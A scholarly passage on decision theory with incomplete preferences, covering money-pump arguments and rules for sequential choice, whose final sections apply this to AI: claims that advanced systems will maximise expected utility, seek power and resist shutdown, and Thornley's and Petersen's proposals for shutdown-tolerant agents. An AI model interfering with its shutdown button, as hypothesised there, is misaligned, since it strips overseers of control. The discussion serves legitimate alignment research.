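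Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot adopt every attitude that we know we would have with more information. For example, one act might yield A+ if a coin lands heads and A if it lands tails, while another yields A on heads and A+ on tails. Before the toss, an agent should be indifferent between the acts, even though she can be certain that she would prefer one of them if she knew how the coin had landed.

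Restricting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose would not help. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. Her informed self would reject not betting however the coin lands, since one of the bets is sure to win, but it may still be irrational for her to bet. A defender of deference therefore has to explain why she may copy her informed self's lack of preference but not attitudes like this rejection, and Francis and Gustafsson find no good explanation.

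A related argument is that the point of choosing well is to obtain outcomes she prefers, and the second act is certain not to give her one. One version of this argument treats states in which she has no preference as neutral, so an act that is better in one state and worse in none is better overall. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Let three states be equally likely.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
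|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

Act X has a better outcome than act Y in state 1, Y has a better outcome than act Z in state 2, and Z has a better outcome than X in state 3. All other pairs of outcomes within each state are incomparable. She would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although all three acts give the same chances of the same jobs.

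The cycle also counts against Strong Competitiveness, a rule that Bales and colleagues find plausible. It requires her to choose a competitive act over one that is not competitive, so in pairwise choices she must choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Competitiveness itself doesn't require this cycle, because it only permits acts and never requires them. But it loses some support if the natural way to strengthen it leads to cycles.

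### An argument through the worst job

Refuting these arguments does not show that she must take the second act. Francis and Gustafsson argue for that conclusion using transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, by which, when comparing two acts, she should ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. They also assume that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect she cares about, she does not mind which state yields which in an even gamble between them.

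For the five jobs, the worst job, W, provides the link between A and B. Suppose again that the three states are equally likely.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | W |
| 2 | W | B | A |
| 3 | B | W | A |
| 4 | B | A | W |

Each act after the first swaps W and a better job between two states and leaves the remaining state unchanged. She is therefore indifferent between each act and the next, and by transitivity between act 1 and act 4. Acts 1 and 4 both yield W in state 3, so she can ignore that state. She must then be indifferent between getting A in state 1 with B in state 2, and getting B in state 1 with A in state 2.

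The same reasoning applies to heads and tails if there is some further state, such as the coin landing on its edge. So getting A on heads and B on tails is exactly as good as getting B on heads and A on tails. Improving A to A+ on tails makes the latter better, so she must prefer B on heads and A+ on tails to A on heads and B on tails.

Hare's analogy assumes from the start that only probabilities matter when outcomes are incomparable. This argument improves on it by assuming this only for outcomes the agent can compare. To resist the argument, someone would have to reject transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or claim that it matters which side of a fair coin yields A and which yields W. Ryan Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* (2019) argues that violating transitivity exposes a person to a more serious form of exploitation than having incomplete preferences does.

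The sure-thing principle is the version of independence that applies to acts, so the argument will not persuade someone who has already given up independence to keep negative dominance. But they can still accept stochastic dominance, which is sufficient reason to choose the second act. The case for the second act is therefore stronger than the case for preferring the gamble on A+ and B to C, since no form of dominance supports that preference.

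### Restricting independence

Lederman proposes keeping negative dominance and restricting independence. In his theory, a lottery is exactly as good as its average bundle if all its prizes are comparable with one another. Stochastic dominance still holds, and independence holds when all the prizes involved are comparable. He proves that these principles are consistent with negative dominance for bundles of apples and oranges. A similar theory for the jobs would let her value a lottery over A+ and W by its expected scores, but it would not rank the even gamble on A+ and B against C.

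The consumer must then reject one of the two steps in the theorem that mix separate gambles, and in this theory she rejects both. An even gamble between gaining and losing four apples is exactly as good as (0, 0), and so is the same gamble with oranges, but a coin toss between the two gambles is not. People who violate independence in Allais's example can say that they value the security of a certain prize. Lederman acknowledges that this explanation does not fit here and that such violations need a new justification. He has found no utility formula for the theory, and does not know whether some version of it could avoid the violation involving the apple and orange gambles.

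### Utility intervals

The interval theory of Manzini and Mariotti gives each lottery a utility and a degree of vagueness, which together define an interval. One lottery is better than another when its whole interval lies higher. Negative dominance always holds if the ends of a lottery's interval are the averages of the corresponding ends for its prizes. This is because one lottery can then lie wholly above another only if one of its prizes lies wholly above a prize of the other.

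Suitable intervals can reproduce the order on the five jobs.

| Option | Interval |
|---|---|
| W | 0 to 10 |
| A | 50 to 60 |
| A+ | 61 to 71 |
| B | 40 to 80 |
| C | 40 to 80 |
| Half A+, half B | 50.5 to 75.5 |

The gamble's interval overlaps C's, so she does not have to prefer the gamble to C. But suppose we add a job B+, scoring 60 and 90, which is better than B and incomparable with A. No intervals can now represent her preferences. The bottom of A+ must be above the top of A, the top of A cannot be below the bottom of B+, and the bottom of B+ must be above the top of B. So A+ would have to lie wholly above B, although the two are incomparable. The theory cannot represent someone who recognises small improvements to both of two incomparable jobs.

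Besides independence, it also gives up stochastic dominance. An even gamble on A+ and C has an interval from 50.5 to 75.5, and an even gamble on A and C has one from 45 to 70. These intervals overlap, so the theory does not rank the gambles, although the only difference is that the first has A+ in place of A. Lederman traces a similar conflict with stochastic dominance to Manzini and Mariotti's independence axiom for incomparability, which negative dominance does not require.

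### Coalitions of utility functions

A third approach keeps independence and gives up transitivity. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, use a family of sets of functions, as in Leonetti's result without transitivity, discussed above. They treat each set as a coalition of a person's possible selves. The person ranks p at least as high as q unless all members of some coalition give q a higher expected utility. If preferences are complete, we can choose the coalitions so that any two share a member. If preferences are instead transitive and continuous, and the space of prizes is compact, each coalition needs only one member, which brings back the unanimity rule.

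Without transitivity, independence no longer conflicts with negative dominance. Suppose the consumer treats lotteries with the same average bundle as equally good. She prefers a lottery with a better average only if, once we remove any chances they share, some remaining prize of the first is better than some remaining prize of the second. Mixing both lotteries with a third only adds shared chances, so independence holds. She is then indifferent between (1, 1) and the gamble between the two trades, and prefers (1, 1) to (0, 0), but does not prefer the gamble to (0, 0).

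Hara and colleagues study what else changes when preferences are complete and continuous but not transitive. As long as there are no cycles of strict preference, any finite set of prizes still contains one that, if received for certain, is at least as good as every lottery over the set, and games between people with such preferences still have equilibria in mixed strategies. But a person may strictly prefer one money lottery to another and yet be willing to sell the preferred one for less, and someone averse to risk may not want to spread her money over three assets.

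Losing transitivity creates a more basic problem for the study of incomplete preferences, because the small-improvement test for distinguishing incomparability from indifference relies on transitivity.

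## Sequences of choices and the argument that gaps can be exploited

A person with gaps in her preferences can make two choices that each look reasonable and end up worse off. Suppose the person with the five jobs has an offer of A+, and a recruiter proposes to swap it for B. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. He then proposes to swap B for A, and she may accept again because she doesn't prefer B to A. She now has A, although she could have kept A+ by refusing both swaps. If A is A+ minus a fee, the recruiter has gained the fee.

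This is the money-pump argument for completeness. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) credits this version to Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) builds a much stronger argument on it.

The argument starts from the pattern that the small-improvement test detects, in which A+ is better than A and B is unranked against both. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) claims that such patterns need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete. Any trouble for someone with gaps in their preferences must therefore come from choosing more than once.

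### The premises

Gustafsson's argument assumes that she knows from the start which offers are coming, since otherwise her loss might only show that the recruiter knew more than she did. It also assumes that choosing either of two incomparable options is never irrational in itself. The other main premises are these:

- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach from that point.
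- Unexploitability: it is irrational to end up with a worse version of what she would have had by refusing every offer.
- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational but her preferences and beliefs are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what she will in fact choose later. (This has nothing to do with the independence axiom.)
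- Preferential invulnerability: if some possible situation forces a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

### Being free to lose and having to lose

Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to accept every step. The recruiter's two swaps are not forcing. If she tosses a coin over each one, she keeps A+ half the time and ends up with B or A a quarter of the time each. When she stops at B, the recruiter has merely traded B for A+, which he may not have wanted to do. The two swaps also don't show that her preferences are irrational, because preferential invulnerability rules out only preferences that force a loss.

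Gustafsson first shows how the agent can avoid this pump. Accepting both swaps is irrational, by unexploitability. If her preferences and beliefs are rational, one of the two choices must be irrational. It cannot be the second, because by separability only A and B matter at that point, and she doesn't prefer B to A. So the first swap is irrational, and by future-choice independence it is irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

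This gives a rule of precaution. She must take what she can have now if waiting would lead to a choice where nothing is better and she might take something worse. Here she must keep A+.

But under the same rule, Gustafsson can construct a pump that she cannot avoid. Let A− be a slightly worse version of A, with scores of 75 and 45, and B− a slightly worse version of B, with scores of 45 and 75. She starts with A+ and knows that she will receive up to four offers, and that the offers will stop once she accepts one.

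| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | she goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A− | she goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | she goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | she keeps A+ |

She reasons by backward induction, starting from the last offer. At offer 4, A+ and B− are incomparable, so she might take either. At offer 3, she can have B now or risk taking B− later, and A+ is no better than B, so precaution requires her to accept B. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between A− and B, which are incomparable, so she might take either. At offer 1, she can have A now or risk taking A− later, and B is no better than A, so she must accept A. She ends up with A, although refusing every offer would have left her with A+.

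The pump uses worse versions of both jobs, so it works only if the gap remains when either job is made slightly worse. Gustafsson assumes that if a gap remains after a small loss to one option, it also remains after some small loss to the other, because whatever makes the options hard to compare should apply in both directions. The two scores guarantee this for the jobs.

A well-known weakness of backward induction is that it often assumes a person would go on choosing rationally at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this assumption with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the person could reach offer 4 without any irrational choice. Then precaution at offer 3 would make refusing B irrational, so she could not have reached offer 4 that way. Similar steps show that she could not reach offer 3 or offer 2 without an irrational choice, so refusing offer 1 is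 irrational.

The argument, if it works, does not require her to have thought about every pair of options. Aumann complained that some comparisons are too complex or far-fetched for anyone to make. But on Gustafsson's reading, completeness requires only that she would rank any two options if she compared them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

The argument's weak point is precaution. At offer 1 she accepts a certain loss because she might later take A−, though nothing would make her take it. She can refuse all four offers without acting against a preference. The case against gaps is therefore weaker than the case against cycles, because Gustafsson can arrange offers so that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can avoid a loss only by acting against a preference at some point.

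Precaution also takes no account of what she expects to choose later. It forbids her to swap A+ for B even if she is certain that she would then keep B, in which case the swap looks harmless. Gustafsson replies that his derivation does not refer to her beliefs, so certainty about her later choice makes no difference. He accepts that the derivation would fail if she were rationally required to stick to whatever rule she uses to break deadlocks, but separability rules out such a requirement.

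### Three rules that prevent the loss

A person with gaps in her preferences can follow a rule that never leads her from A+ to A. She could fix one Aumann utility before the offers begin, refuse anything worse than an option she has already passed up, or plan the whole sequence in advance.

| Rule | Keep A+ | Swap once, for B | Swap twice, for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise u1 + u2 | required | forbidden | forbidden |
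| Maximise u1 + 3u2 | forbidden | required | forbidden |
| Take nothing worse than an option passed up | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Follow a plan that no other plan beats | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

Any fixed Aumann utility u prevents the double swap. Making both swaps would require u(B) ≥ u(A+) and u(A) ≥ u(B), and so u(A) ≥ u(A+), which is impossible because she prefers A+ to A. The drawback is that her choices now look exactly like those of someone with complete preferences. Gustafsson argues that if she must change her preferences to escape a money pump, the original ones still seem irrational. But she can use u1 + u2 to decide what to do without coming to believe that A+ is better than B, and following it never requires her to act against a strict preference.

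Thornley proposes the second rule, which is never to choose an option strictly worse than one already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, she may no longer take A. Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what choices are coming, and she uses backward induction. Suppose she gave up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She would not have done so if both were worse than X. The rule could make her act against a preference only by excluding one of them, say Y, for being worse than X when she prefers Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and she would not have given up X.

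The rule also blocks the four-offer pump. If she refuses A at offer 1, she cannot take A− at offer 2. If she refuses B at offer 3, she cannot take B− at offer 4, so she keeps A+. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and A+ is better, so a cautious person who trusts herself to follow the rule will now refuse offer 1. Gustafsson's own general principle of precaution supports this once we exclude choices that break the rule.

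But considering the options she has turned down does not always prevent a loss. Suppose she starts with A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If she keeps A, she misses A+, even though she has not taken anything worse than an option she had already turned down. Bewley's suggestion that people keep what they have unless something is clearly better leads to the same loss.

An agent can deal with both cases by planning the whole sequence. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a rule called dynamic strong maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and follows one of these that no other plan beat earlier on. In the A+, B, A sequence, the plan that ends with A is worse than keeping A+, so the rule excludes it even after A+ is no longer available. In the reversed sequence, the rule excludes keeping A because the plan that ends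 with A+ is better.

Petersen proves that an agent who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof doesn't require transitivity and assumes only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, which is also the condition for a complete extension to exist. This holds whether the agent re-evaluates its plans at each step or uses a form of backward induction. The backward-induction result also covers uncertain events whose probabilities depend on the agent's later plans.

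Petersen also shows that, when there is no uncertainty, even an agent that takes each offer without looking ahead can avoid being forced into a loss. Such an agent is forced to swap only if it strictly prefers what it is offered, and a series of forced swaps can end in a loss only if its preferences contain a cycle. Gustafsson's four offers force a loss only when precaution is added to the preferences.

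Gustafsson replies to rules of this kind in discussing resolute choice. He agrees that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to follow a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it, but he sees no reason for such a requirement. Suppose someone planned to keep A+ and has reached offer 4. She rejected the plan ending with B− only because she could have had B instead. B is no longer available, so it is hard to say why taking B− would now be irrational. On this view, caring about the lost B would be like caring about a sunk cost.

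This may well show that she could not be criticised for taking B− at that moment, but not that she will take it or should plan as though she might. She needs only a settled habit of keeping A+, and Gustafsson permits every choice the habit involves. His argument therefore supports completeness for someone who cannot rely on her own habits, or who thinks it irrational to take them into account. For anyone else, it supports adopting a rule for sequences of choices.

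### Whether the gaps are still there

After swapping A+ for B, she refuses A every time. If she had started with a free choice between A and B, she might have taken A. Her refusal depends on having passed up A+, so a complete ranking of the jobs alone does not explain it. Someone who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that she prefers B to A.

Thornley's rule can exclude more options as she passes up more jobs. Passing up A+ excludes A and W but leaves B and C open, and passing up C as well excludes no more of the five jobs. An observer would need to see her face the same choice from different starting points to tell whether her choices depend on what she has passed up or simply follow a ranking.

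Someone who plans may still take C from a menu of A, B and C, which someone who maximises an Aumann utility never does. The planner can therefore choose an option that no expected-utility function compatible with her preferences would recommend.

### What the arguments prove about artificial agents

Much of the recent debate concerns artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced system must behave like an expected-utility maximiser. Thornley summarises the reasoning as follows. Coherence theorems show that any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Sufficiently advanced systems will not pursue dominated strategies, so they will be representable as maximising expected utility. Writers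 who accept this argument often add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem link expected utility to axioms that include completeness, and neither is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that a person with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

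Money-pump arguments are what remains, and these rest on substantive premises that an agent may not satisfy. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they give no separate support to expected utility if the argument for completeness fails. (His argument against cycles of strict preference does not depend on completeness.)

Thornley also points out that Gustafsson argues that rationality requires completeness, while the AI safety researchers want to predict that advanced systems will satisfy it. Separability might be a sound principle of rationality and still be little help in predicting how a machine will behave, since the machine could have been built to remember what it has turned down. Thornley's reply is a convincing objection to the claim that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to make preferences complete, but it leaves open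 whether some other pressure would complete them.

### Wentworth and Lorell's argument for completing preferences

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, describe such a pressure. Suppose an agent with the same preferences over jobs swaps only when it gets something strictly better. It has an even chance of starting with A and being offered B, or starting with B and being offered A+. It refuses in both cases, so it has an even chance of ending up with A or B. If it had committed in advance to accepting both swaps, it would have had an even chance of B or A+, which is better.

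The commitment amounts to ranking A+ above B and B above A, so it fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. If one situation is more likely than the other, the agent can commit to accepting one of the swaps only some of the time. Its overall chance of ending up with B then stays the same, and probability moves only from A to A+. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and that only something like a utility maximiser has no further reason to change.

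Refusing both swaps is a mistake for an agent that can plan before it learns which situation it will face, but it is the only one of the agent's four plans that is worse than another.

| Plan | Equally likely results | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | A or B | 65 and 65 |
| Accept only B for A | B in both cases | 50 and 80 |
| Accept only A+ for B | A or A+ | 85 and 55 |
| Accept both swaps | B or A+ | 70 and 70 |

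Petersen's rule forbids refusing both swaps and allows the other three plans. The agent gets the improvement that Wentworth and Lorell describe without deciding how A and B compare. It has no reason to commit itself further, since none of the three remaining plans is better than another.

Each of the three still maximises some weighted average of the scores. Accepting only A+ for B is best under u1, accepting only B for A is best under u2, and accepting both is best when u1 has a weight of 0.4 and u2 a weight of 0.6. More generally, Evren's theorem about convex menus implies that if the agent can also randomise among its plans, any plan that no other plan beats is best under some weighted average. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that an agent who avoids every such loss will look like an expected-utility maximiser to someone who sees only the plan it follows, although the agent's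 preferences do not determine which maximiser it will look like.

The argument is stronger for agents that do not plan. An agent that considers only the current swap will not notice what it is missing, so it has no reason of its own to change. But its designers might notice, or a training process that rewards good results might gradually favour agents that accept both swaps. The theorems and money pumps do not show whether training would remove gaps in this way, which is an empirical question.

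### Shutdown, and whether planning fills the gaps at the start

The question matters in practice because Thornley's *The shutdown problem* proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, so that they are useful but do not resist being shut down. In the comments on his post, Petersen explains how gaps might help. An agent with complete preferences over possible futures would strictly prefer some futures to others in which it shuts down at a different time, which would give it a reason to interfere with the shutdown button. An agent with gaps between such futures need not mind if their probabilities change.

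Petersen uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choices narrow the options an agent is free to take, until it acts as if its preferences were complete. He argues that his rule does not cause this when the agent knows the sequence of choices it faces or has probabilities for how it will unfold. In his example, a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will stop, but it was free to go either way, so walking towards the hay does not mean it prefers hay.

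An agent may also face choices it had never conceived of. Petersen proves that, when such choices involve no chance events, no trammelling occurs if no new outcomes appear. If new outcomes do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far trammelling can go, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

Wentworth objects in the comments that the rule does all the trammelling at the start. The agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thinks that, for shutdown, the agent's behavior matters and the other plans it might have picked do not. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the button might then stop its operators from pressing it.

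Petersen replies that one choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that takes B from a menu of A, A+ and B may take A+ when it faces the same menu again, so someone who inferred a preference for B would make false predictions. This is a good reply if the agent faces many separate problems. It is less helpful if the agent makes a single plan for its whole existence, because the agent then never faces the same menu again and an observer sees only one course of action.

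Petersen and Thornley agree more about shutdown than they first appear to. Petersen accepts that being free to choose either kind of future is not enough to keep an agent from interfering with the shutdown button, and says that the rest of Thornley's proposal places further requirements on how the agent chooses between lotteries. Gaps in preference may remove one motive for resisting shutdown, but an agent that chooses arbitrarily when it has no preference could still pick a plan that involves resisting.
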